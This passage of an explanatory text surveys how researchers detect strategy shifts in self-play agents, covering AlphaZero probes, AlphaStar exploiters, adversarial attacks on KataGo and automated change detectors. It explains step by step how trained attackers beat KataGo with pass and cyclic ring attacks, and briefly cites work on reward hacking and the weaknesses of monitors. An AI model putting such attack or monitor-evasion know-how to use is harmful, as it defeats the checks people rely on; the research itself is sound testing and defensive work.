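White has 20 possible first moves in chess, and the untrained network gave each of them a probability of about 5%. These probabilities changed little for 25,000 steps. Then the network rapidly came to favour e4, in which White advances the king's pawn two squares. McGrath and colleagues report that the network adopted e4 within a window of 10,000 steps, or 1% of training, and that adopting both e4 and d4, the other popular first move, took about 30,000 steps. The combined probability of Black's four standard replies to e4 rose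 from 20% to 80% between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, a span of 3.5% of the run.

These are the most precise dates for any shift covered so far, but the percentages depend on the length of the training run, which McGrath and colleagues call arbitrary. They also expect that the shift would begin at a different point if the program updated the networks that generate its practice games more or less often.

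Closely spaced checkpoints can also reveal short-lived preferences. In positions where both sides had advanced their king's pawns, the network quickly came to favour two continuations for White, a pawn move and a knight move, then dropped the pawn move almost as quickly.

### How a probe works

Each of the 20 layers in AlphaZero's network turns a position into 16,384 numbers, called activations. Call this list z. A concept c assigns a number to each position, such as how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. The probe estimates that number as a weighted sum,

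g(z) = w · z + b,

and the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − c(xₙ))² + λ (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|),

where xₙ is the nth of N positions and zₙ its activations. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero. This keeps the probe simple, which matters because a powerful model could work out the concept for itself, and its success would then be no evidence about AlphaZero.

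McGrath and colleagues fitted such probes to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They scored each probe by

r² = 1 − Σ (c − g)² / Σ (c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Because the positions stay the same from checkpoint to checkpoint, a rise in the score must come from a change in the network.

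The team used two controls. They trained some probes to predict random numbers, to check that the method could not recover just anything, and trained others on the raw description of the board, to see what the network's calculations added. Because the board already contains all the information about a position, a probe measures how easy the network has made it to extract a concept.

One concept was the overall evaluation of a position by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. The score for this concept was very low at first, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, passed 0.75 midway through the network by 64,000 steps, and levelled off at 128,000. Many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. Each of these step counts is double the one before, which suggests that the team probed only a few widely spaced checkpoints. If so, a concept dated to 32,000 steps could have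 begun to form at any time after 16,000, and the probes date changes less precisely than the move preferences do.

A second kind of fit tested which concepts predicted AlphaZero's forecast of the result. The forecast came to depend on material, the value of each side's remaining pieces, mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, an interval covering 2% of the run. King safety and threats became important from about 32,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero had to learn the value of material before it learned openings, because a sound opening gives a tangible advantage only to a player who knows what the pieces are worth.

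### Kramnik's reading of the games

The team also asked Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, to read games between checkpoints. He received a random sample of 100 games from each of three pairings: 16,000 steps against 32,000, 32,000 against 64,000, and 64,000 against 128,000. Pairing different versions helps expose weaknesses that stay hidden when an agent plays a copy with the same weaknesses.

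Kramnik gave his assessment before seeing the other results. He found that the 16,000-step version often misjudged exchanges of pieces and lost games because of it, while the 32,000-step version had a solid grasp of material. In the later pairings, he thought the versions differed mainly in how they judged attacks on the king. This order agrees well with the one found in AlphaZero's forecasts, although the team had chosen which checkpoints he would see.

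He also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics, which bring gains within a few moves, before longer-term positional play. To test this, the team played 1,000 games between successive versions from ten tactical openings and 1,000 from ten positional ones. Counting draws as half a win, the 64,000-step version scored 89.1% against the 32,000-step version in the tactical openings and 87.7% in the positional ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The 128,000-step version scored 70.6% and 67.0% against the 64,000-step version, a wider gap that is less likely to be due to chance. McGrath and colleagues still call the evidence circumstantial, and ten openings of each kind is a small selection.

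Kramnik's observations came from reading games after the run and are graded "stated". The rapid adoption of e4 is graded "inferred", since the team most likely found it in the curves of move preferences. Whether anyone at DeepMind had noticed either change in earlier AlphaZero runs is "not reported".

### Four runs, two defences

The probes gave very similar results in a second training run. The openings varied more. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move. Black can respond by bringing out the other knight, which is called the Berlin defence, or by advancing a pawn to challenge the bishop. Four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions ended with these preferences:

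| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight (Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Averaged over the four runs, the knight move gets 49% and the pawn move 45%, but none of the runs had a split close to this. McGrath and colleagues are not surprised that the runs differ, because the two defences are nearly equal according to chess theory. The timing of a change in one run may therefore hold for another when the game favours the change, as with the value of material, but not when two strategies are about equally good.

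### Corner sequences in Go

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned Go starting from random play in about three days and 4.9 million games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) includes a timeline of the joseki it played, which are standard sequences of moves that players learn for the corners. The researchers made the timeline by searching the self-play games, without running new tests on checkpoints.

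For five sequences common among professionals, the timeline gives the hour at which each first occurred. This is a poor date for a strategy shift, because the program deliberately added randomness to its moves, and in millions of games a sequence can turn up by accident long before the program favours it. For five others, the timeline gives an hour at which each was the most frequent sequence. The most frequent was a weak corner move at 10 hours and the 3-3 invasion at 47 hours. In the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play, a player places a stone deep in the opponent's corner. AlphaGo Zero later came to prefer a new variation.

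Even the most common sequences were rare. The frequency scales on the published graphs end at 3.5% or lower, so someone watching a few games could easily have missed one sequence replacing another as the most common.

Silver and colleagues write that learning "progressed smoothly" on the Elo scale over the same three days, without the swings and forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. The agent's rating kept rising as it took up and abandoned corner sequences. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver recalled that "we saw this beautiful timeline of discovery". He placed the timeline in the program's 40-day run, but the published one covers the three-day run. The team probably noticed the changing favourites through these counts, so the grade is "inferred". When they first looked at the counts is "not reported".

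### The late learning of ladders

In a ladder, a player traps enemy stones by driving them along a diagonal, sometimes from one side of the board to the other (Facebook AI, 2019). Human beginners learn ladders early because each move is forced and easy to foresee. AlphaGo Zero had learned the fundamentals of life and death (which groups of stones can survive) by 19 hours into training. Silver and colleagues were surprised that it learned ladders only "much later", but they don't give the hour or say how they found out, so the grade is "not reported".

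In *ELF OpenGo* (2019), Tian, Ma and colleagues at Facebook rebuilt AlphaZero for Go and trained it on 1.5 million batches of positions. They collected 100 ladder positions and tested the program on them throughout training, according to a passage of the paper quoted in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*. The program's handling of ladders improved, got worse after the team reduced the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network), and then recovered, though it still made mistakes late in training.

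The team most likely noticed the temporary decline through this test, so the case is marked "inferred". They had reason to write the test only because Silver and colleagues had already reported the problem. The decline followed a change the trainers had made, so dating shifts from checkpoints also requires a record of the training settings.

Tian and colleagues computed an Elo rating by comparing each version with the one just before it, and this rating mostly rose. A second rating, which measured each version against a mixture of all the others, showed a separate loss of skill between 300,000 and 400,000 batches that the first rating did not show. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes a more recent Go program that also learned concepts such as life and death and territory purely from self-play. The program's developers tracked training with a curve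 that adds up scores across its past networks. Like other ratings, this curve cannot show when the program learned any one of those concepts.

### Hex, where play improved before the probes did

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested 21 checkpoints of another researcher's AlphaZero-style agent for nine concepts that human players use. The simplest is the bridge, a pair of stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other to connect the stones.

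For each concept, the researchers trained probes on 2,500 artificial boards. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, so that the boards held the same information but made no sense as Hex. Probes easily detected two concepts near the edge of the board, but they did almost as well on the scrambled boards, so the probes' success was weak evidence that the agent had learned anything about those concepts.

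The team also tested whether the agent could use the concepts. For the bridge, they built 100 positions in which the opponent attacks a bridge and the agent wins only if it fills the right cell. The agent began to improve on such tests about halfway through training, before the probes' accuracy began to rise, so the probes would have given late warning of the new behaviour. Lovering and colleagues' explanation is that the search found the right replies by looking ahead, and the network learned the concepts later as it came to imitate the search.

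In the agent's output, the correct move became more likely relative to the alternatives well before the agent played it reliably. The timing is approximate because neighbouring checkpoints are about 5% of training apart. This order of events is graded "stated". The tests revealed the early change, but they could only have done so after training.

An agent can fail a test even if it has learned the concept. In Hex, a cell is dead if filling it cannot affect the result. At the end of training, the agent still filled dead cells in 25% of the tests. An agent that has already secured a win loses nothing by wasting a move, so training does little to discourage such moves.

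### Information that an agent doesn't use

A successful probe is also weak evidence that the agent uses the information the probe detects. Suppose researchers probe the burglars' network for whether the skylight is open. The probe might succeed at 20 million episodes because the network processes a picture of the whole house, even though the burglars keep using the door until 40 million. The probe might also be detecting something correlated with open skylights, such as warm weather.

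*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a related gap in a chess network, where learned preferences override the network's own look-ahead. Researchers could test whether AlphaZero uses a concept by altering the activations that encode it and seeing whether the moves change. Neither McGrath and colleagues nor Lovering and colleagues did this. McGrath and colleagues point out that altering activations may push the network into a state it never reaches in play, and that chess concepts are hard to separate. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check.

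Probing is harder still when the concept concerns the agent's own plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks when such concepts emerged in an agent that learned without opponents. The researchers tested a checkpoint every million steps (0.4% of the run) for the first 50 million of 250 million steps. They had to train new probes for each checkpoint because the correct answers depended on what the agent would do, which changed during training. The concepts mostly emerged early and then improved slightly. But these probes can become more accurate either because the network represents its plans better or because the agent's behaviour has become easier to predict.

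### Changes that nobody thought to test

All these tests start from concepts that people have named, and McGrath and colleagues warn that this risks overlooking anything outside their list. They also used a method that breaks activations into recurring patterns without using human concepts. It produced 720 patterns from the fully trained network, and most of those in the later layers remain unexplained.

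Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for unnamed concepts by comparing checkpoints. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. For each position, they looked for a pattern of activity that was stronger in the line of play the search chose than in lines it rejected. To check that a pattern was useful, they tried to teach it to an earlier checkpoint, the latest one that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the test positions for that concept. This teaching test alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Four top grandmasters who studied examples of the surviving concepts then got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

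The choice of pupil also gives a rough date, because the agent must have learned most of the concept after that checkpoint. The first step, finding positions where two versions disagree, doesn't require a concept. If a team counted disagreements between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints, a sudden rise would show when play had changed, and the positions where the versions disagreed would be a good place to start looking for what had changed. The result would depend on the positions tested, because a set of openings cannot reveal a new endgame strategy.

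A single summary number takes less work to track but is more likely to miss a strategy shift. McGrath and colleagues used entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, to measure how widely AlphaZero spread its first-move probabilities p. The entropy fell from 4.32 bits, the value for 20 equally likely moves, to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three runs. Entropy measures this narrowing without requiring a choice of which move to track. But if an agent switched from playing e4 in 90% of games to playing d4 in 90%, with the other probabilities unchanged, the entropy would stay the same.

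These studies used their results to explain how the agents had learned, so there was little need for the results during training. Much of the testing could still have been done then. While AlphaGo Zero's network trained, a separate part of the program evaluated a new checkpoint every 1,000 steps by playing 400 games between it and the best version so far. Recording a network's move preferences in a few hundred fixed positions would have taken far less computation than those games.

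## Opponents trained to find weaknesses

Researchers who test saved checkpoints can only look for things that somebody has already thought of. An attacker, an agent trained solely to beat one other agent, can find weaknesses that nobody anticipated, because it is rewarded for winning by any means. In 2022, researchers used an attacker to find a serious weakness in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, which enthusiasts and professionals had been using for three years.

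### Using an attacker as an alarm

The trainers load a checkpoint of the agent they want to examine, called the victim, and stop it from learning. They then train a second agent, the attacker, by having it play the victim repeatedly. The attacker usually loses at first, but if its win rate climbs sharply, it has found something the victim can't handle.

Let φ(w, v) again stand for the expected reward of agent w against agent v in a symmetric zero-sum game. The most that any opponent can win from v is

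E(v) = max φ(w, v), taken over all possible opponents w.

Game theorists call this v's exploitability. In a large game nobody can compute it exactly, but any attacker's result against v gives a lower bound. A successful attack therefore proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because the attacker may have been poor. Self-play measures φ(v, v), which is zero however large E(v) is.

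A jump in the win rate is harder to interpret if the victim is still learning. Suppose a burglar wins 20% of its games against the guards on Monday and 70% on Friday, after both sides have trained. The trainers could play Friday's burglar against Monday's guards. If it wins 70% of those games, the guards already had the weakness on Monday and the burglar has since found it. If it wins 20%, and Monday's burglar wins 70% against Friday's guards, the guards have changed. In either case, someone still has to watch the games to learn what the burglar is doing.

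### AlphaStar's exploiters

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which reached the top league of human players in StarCraft II, against opponents trained to find its weaknesses. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) why it is hard to discover new strategies in the game through self-play alone. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will lose more often when it first tries aircraft, because it handles them badly. Training then pushes it back to ground units.

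Twelve agents learned together for 44 days. Each of the game's three factions had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, all of which started from networks that imitated human play. The program regularly saved frozen copies of the agents, called players, and had almost 900 by the end. Main agents had to do well against all opponents. Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

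A main agent played 35% of its games against current main agents and 50% against saved players. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old main players that it had forgotten how to beat. When agent A needed a saved opponent, the program chose player B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over all candidates C. The usual choice was f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours the opponents that A finds hardest. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about A's own strength. The table gives the resulting probabilities for an invented agent with three possible opponents, taking p = 2.

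| A's win rate against the opponent | Chance of selection with (1 − x)² | Chance of selection with x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% |

The first rule matters for exploits that few players use. If A chose opponents evenly from 900 players, it would meet a single successful exploiter about once in 900 games, so it could keep losing to that player with little effect on its overall win rate.

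The program saved a main exploiter when it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when its time ran out, and then reset it to the imitation network. Vinyals and colleagues used this threshold to supply the main agents with opponents, but it could also have alerted them to weaknesses in the main agents if the log recorded which exploiters had passed 70% and which had run out of time.

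In smaller experiments with one map and one faction, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824, and a measure of how well the whole league resists exploitation rose from 6% to 62%. The same experiments give another example of a weakness that Elo ratings don't reflect. Agents trained by naive self-play had almost the same rating as agents that also met past players (1,519 against 1,540), but their win rate against their most difficult past version averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the agents that also met past players.

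Over the 44 days, the agents also changed which units they built. The exploiters quickly tried many different armies, while the main agents explored more slowly. The team also calculated which mixture of saved players was hardest to exploit at each point in training, and it usually consisted mostly of recent players. Player 40, for example, entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents completely dominated it. The calculation shows when better agents appeared, but not whether they had a new strategy or played an old one more skilfully.

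Vinyals and colleagues present their results as ratings, win rates and unit counts. They don't describe a particular weakness that an exploiter exposed, or how the team noticed one, so the grade is "not reported".

The exploiters became less successful as training went on, which the team takes as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. The exploiters may also have been too weak to find the remaining weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters with specific goals are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's were. AlphaStar also played against people, but it used anonymous accounts, so they had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches don't directly measure how exploitable it would be in repeated play.

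### The first attack on KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trace the idea of attacking a self-play agent this way to work that Adam Gleave and others published in 2020. Gleave's team trained attackers against the simulated humanoids of Bansal and colleagues. An attacker in such a contest can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's movements. But the humanoids were worse than people at their sports, which may be the only reason they were vulnerable.

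Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked the Go program KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo learned through self-play and combines a neural network with a search. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that it plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits. Training its latest network at the time had taken the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100 graphics processor.

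The attacker started with a random network, so it would have lost almost every game against the latest KataGo. The team therefore trained it against an older checkpoint first and switched to a stronger one each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. The attacker could run KataGo's network to predict replies while planning its moves, but it could not access the network's weights.

The attacker trained for 20.4 GPU days, using 0.13% of the computing that went into training KataGo. It then won 1,047 of 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. The attacker claimed one corner and left stones scattered through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the attacker also passed, and the game ended. KataGo lost because the rules gave it no points for an area that still contained enemy stones.

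Human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting, but KataGo had trained under the rules used in these games, and the team had turned off its optional features for human-style play. After its last move, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%.

Wang and colleagues saw the early pass in the attacker's games and checked that it was the cause by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The grade is "stated". They found the weakness by training an opponent and understood it by watching games. Forbidding these passes also created a new weakness. Another attacker learned to set up standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the patched KataGo, unable to pass, had to make the losing move.

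### The cyclic attack

The team then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, which exposed a far more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker first places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. While KataGo plays elsewhere, the attacker slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually predicts victory with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often this prediction changes only one move before the capture.

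Both attacks also work against unpatched KataGo. The table gives the attackers' win rates against that version, with a dash where there is no comparable figure.

| KataGo's visits per move | Pass attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 15% | – |
| 4,096 | – | 97.3% |
| 1 million | – | 82% |
| 10 million | – | 72% |

The last two rates come from 50 games each, so they could easily be ten points too high or too low. With ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. More search makes the attack harder but doesn't remove the weakness. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move when the team gave it a billion visits.

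The cyclic attacker took 2,223 GPU days to train, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, although an earlier version trained with 7.6% already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attacker is not a strong Go player: a novice on the team beat it, and it ranked among beginners in more than 2,300 games on a public server. Its poor play matters because winning through better Go would be little evidence of any particular weakness in KataGo.

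Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the attack against several Go programs.

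David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network may judge whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone and counting the empty points beside them. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, so the network may count the same points again and overestimate how safe the group is. The team found some support for the idea that the ring itself matters. Changing a single stone to break the ring, without changing who was winning, strongly altered a few parts of the network's internal activity.

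Wang and colleagues write that they learned of this weakness only after training the attacker, so the grade for a trained opponent is "stated". They don't say who first noticed the rings in the attacker's games. Their wording leaves open whether someone else had already seen a Go program misjudge a ring, but nobody was known to have exploited the weakness consistently.

### Defences since 2022

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions in which the attack was under way. Over the next six months, the original attacker's win rate fell steadily. Against a network from May 2023, the attacker won about 6% of games when the network played without search and none of 400 games when the network used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended networks for 1,155 GPU days, and it started winning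 again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New attackers beat all of them:

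| Defence | Visits per move | New cyclic attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the victims different amounts of search.

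Another attacker exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It led the December 2023 network to give away two stones in a position where the rules against repeating an earlier board stopped KataGo from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, and training the attacker took 6% as much compute as training KataGo. In February 2024, Wu added examples of the attack to KataGo's training positions.

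The nine-round experiment also supports the doubt about AlphaStar's exploiters. Three of the attackers did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, but the ninth attacker beat every version, including those three. The three attackers' poor results therefore didn't show that those versions were secure. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these attackers had probably got stuck during training.

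All the defences worked well against attacks that KataGo had already faced. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less computing and searches for situations that an agent handles badly, without training an attacker. It would suit a weakness that shows up in a single position better than one that takes a hundred moves to set up.

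### Why the usual signals missed it

KataGo's networks kept getting stronger through more than 56 million training games, but the cyclic attacker still won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, that is an average reward of about 0.95, so KataGo's exploitability was at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1. Meanwhile, its rating was rising and its self-play reward curve would have stayed at zero.

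The other signals would have done little better. People had watched and played against KataGo since 2019, but rings are rare in normal games, so a count of captured rings would also have stayed close to zero. KataGo's whole training history is public, so anyone could have tested old checkpoints on ring positions, but they would first have needed to suspect that rings were a problem.

Self-play probably missed the weakness because both players had it. To exploit rings, an agent would have to spend a hundred moves building a position that its own network rated as hopeless. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage this kind of exploration. The usual type of network is a less likely cause because the vision transformer also lost, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

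### Whether a standing weakness counts as a shift

The attack on KataGo revealed a long-standing weakness in how it judged rings of stones. This was not a strategy shift, because KataGo did not change its strategy when the attacker started to win. Attackers can still provide evidence about shifts in other cases.

One way to trace a weakness through training is to play the same attacker against many checkpoints. The cyclic attacker also did very well against a KataGo checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, so the weakness had lasted for at least the remaining three quarters. It did worse against a much earlier checkpoint. Pelrine's team attributed this to that version making many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the ring. A low win rate for the attacker therefore doesn't show that a checkpoint has learned to defend against the attack. The same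 attacker's win rate also fell after December 2022, but that reflected a real change in KataGo, which Wu made deliberately over several months.

The attacker's own training shows something much closer to an abrupt shift. After training, an expert on the team reviewed games from saved checkpoints, spaced about 10% of the 545-million-step run apart, with five games against each of four versions of KataGo. At first the attacker had no consistent strategy. By about 220 million steps, it was luring KataGo into building a large group with few empty points beside it, usually not a ring, and surrounding that group with stones that KataGo could capture. By about 270 million steps, it was mostly using the cyclic attack. The change took at most about 9% of the run, and perhaps much less, since the expert had no games from in between. The grade for this case is "stated".

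The attacker trained against KataGo rather than a copy of itself, so this was not strictly self-play. The trainers also kept replacing its opponent with a stronger one, which may have prompted some of the changes. Even so, the attacker needed a strategy that KataGo had never developed in its own games, and the sampled games show roughly when it found one.

With the new strategy, the attacker still struggled against KataGo searching at 4,096 visits until nearly 500 million steps, probably because KataGo could foresee the capture. The attacker then learned to set traps that became inescapable more moves before the capture, and its win rate rose sharply. Its average losing margin, in points, had been shrinking gradually before that, so a plot of that margin would have shown progress while the win rate was still low.

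The rise looks more abrupt when measured in training steps than in computing. It took up roughly the last tenth of the attacker's training steps. But games against a deeply searching KataGo require a lot of computing, and the climb from 65% to 94% alone used 457 GPU days, about a fifth of the attacker's total.

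## Automated detectors of behavioural change

Training an attacker can take a lot of computing, as it did against KataGo. A change detector, which raises an alarm when behaviour departs from its earlier pattern, usually needs much less, and nobody has to describe the new behaviour in advance.

### The cumulative sum

One standard detector, the cumulative sum, comes from factory quality control. Let x_t be a measurement at checkpoint t and m its usual average. The detector starts a running total at zero and updates it at every checkpoint:

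S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k).

The detector raises an alarm when its running total, S_t, exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k stops ordinary fluctuations from adding up. According to the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides, the best k is half the size of the shift the user wants to catch. The total never falls below zero, because otherwise a long normal period would make it negative and delay the alarm.

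Suppose the burglars' trainers choose 500 fixed situations and measure, at every checkpoint, how much the burglars' choices differ from those of a reference checkpoint. The usual value is m = 1.0, and the trainers set the allowance k = 0.25 and the alarm threshold h = 2. When the burglars discover the roof, the measurement jumps to 2.0 and stays there. Each checkpoint now adds 2.0 − 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75 to the total, which goes from 0.75 to 1.5 to 2.25 and triggers the alarm at the third checkpoint. With one checkpoint per million episodes, the trainers would learn of the change about three million episodes after it happened, instead of on Monday morning. They would still have to watch some games to learn that it involved the roof.

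Real measurements fluctuate, so a detector sometimes raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The statistics software company SAS lists three main methods for choosing h and k. One uses the average number of samples before an alarm, which should be large in normal conditions and small after a shift. The table gives approximate values of this average for the burglars' detector, assuming the measurements have independent, bell-shaped random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5.

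| Threshold h | Checkpoints needed to detect the jump to 2.0 | Checkpoints between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 40 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 340 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 2,600 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 19,000 |

For a jump this large, raising the threshold h from 2 to 4 is worthwhile because it delays detection by fewer than three checkpoints and makes false alarms more than 50 times rarer. The added delay is longer for small shifts. A jump to only 1.3 would take about 20 checkpoints to detect with h = 2 and about 50 with h = 4.

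Tracking more measurements also produces more false alarms. Trainers who don't know what to expect will want to track many, but with 100 independent measurements and h = 2, they would get a false alarm every three or four checkpoints and would probably soon stop investigating the alarms.

A bigger difficulty is that a learning agent, unlike a factory machine, is supposed to change. Burglars who only get quicker will also drift away from the reference checkpoint and eventually set off the alarm without any new strategy. The trainers could keep updating m, but then m would adjust to a slow shift in strategy as well. They could compare each checkpoint with the one before it, but then a shift shows up only while it is happening. If the burglars changed their habits between two checkpoints, the measurement might rise to 2.0 once and fall back, and the total would never get past 0.75, so with these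 settings the detector would miss the most abrupt shift of all. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports related trouble in a study of 15,247 training episodes, where shifting conditions, the burden of false alarms and agents' adaptation made the countermeasures harder to use in practice.

A similar running total can help an agent during a game. The method in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) tracks the error in assuming that the opponent is following a particular policy, corrected so that it does not grow while the assumption holds. When the error shows that the opponent has switched policies, the agent changes its reply. The method detects a player changing plans during play, whereas a training monitor has to detect a change in what the player has learned.

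### Grouping behaviour without labels

A single distance shows that behaviour changed but not how. MOHBA, a program that Omidshafiei and colleagues tested on OpenAI's hide-and-seek checkpoints, gives more detail. It takes trajectories, step-by-step records of the game's state and the agents' actions, and doesn't need the rewards or the agents' networks. For each trajectory it produces a joint code z, a short list of numbers describing what the agents did together, and an individual code zᵢ for each agent i. Trajectories with similar codes should show similar behaviour.

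MOHBA learns these codes by trying to imitate the agents. It compresses a trajectory τ into codes and then has to predict each agent's actions from the state of the game and that agent's own code. Training maximises

E[Σ log π(aᵢ | s, zᵢ)] − β { E[Σ KL(q(zᵢ|τ) ‖ p(zᵢ|z))] + KL(q(z|τ) ‖ p(z)) },

where q is the program's estimate of a code after it has seen the trajectory, p is its expectation beforehand, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula has three parts:

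- The sum of logarithms is larger when the program predicts the actions aᵢ well, so the codes have to carry information about behaviour.
- The KL term for the individual codes penalises any that the joint code could not have predicted, which ties the two levels together.
- The KL term for the joint code penalises codes that stray from an overall pattern made of several bell curves, which encourages the codes to form separate groups.

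The number β sets the weight of the two penalties.

Omidshafiei and colleagues first tried this on three agents that earned rewards for reaching any of three equally distant hills. They trained the agents 50 times and picked out two runs with similar final rewards. The agents had ended up on different hills. Reward curves could not have revealed how behaviour differed between the runs, but the joint codes were clearly different, and the individual codes showed that only one of the three agents behaved the same way in both.

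The second test is closer to detecting a shift. Two agents could each go to region A, go to region B or stay outside. Both earned 1 per step if both were in A or if one was in A and the other in B, and nothing otherwise. Across 50 runs, MOHBA found three main groups of joint behaviour, which matched the three rewarded combinations. In one run the agents settled on one combination and kept it. In another they switched repeatedly between two combinations, and the individual codes showed that only one agent was changing its behaviour.

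The steady agent must have been going to A, since B gives a reward only if the partner goes to A. Its partner could then get the same reward in either region, so the switching would have barely changed the reward curve. Omidshafiei and colleagues call these switches changepoints, but they show them in plots of the codes over training, which a person has to read. They probably noticed the switches by reading these plots, so the case is classed as "inferred".

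It is unclear how much the two levels of codes help. A simpler version with only a joint code was much worse at predicting actions but grouped similar trajectories almost as tightly. The simpler version might be enough for somebody who only wants to know that behaviour has changed.

For hide-and-seek, the researchers took four checkpoints that people at OpenAI had labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". They recorded 100 trajectories from each, with two hiders and two seekers, and shuffled them together. MOHBA's groups matched the labels well, although ramp defence was slightly closer to fort building than to ramp use, perhaps because seekers struggle to reach the hiders in both defensive strategies. A monitor that relied on these distances might therefore have misclassified ramp defence as a partial return to fort building.

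This was easier than noticing a shift during training. People had already found the four behaviours and chosen a clear example of each, so the program only had to sort them again. It learned its codes from all four at once, whereas a live monitor would have to detect that new games did not fit any group it had already learned. The four checkpoints didn't include box surfing, the strategy that had surprised OpenAI's team. The analysis used agents that had finished training years earlier.

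Omidshafiei and colleagues say that following behaviour throughout training would require storing very large sets of trajectories. They suggest a version of their method that learns its groups as data arrive and can discard old data. Another option they suggest is to save only trajectories that don't fit the groups a trained model has already learned, which would come close to a change detector.

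### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

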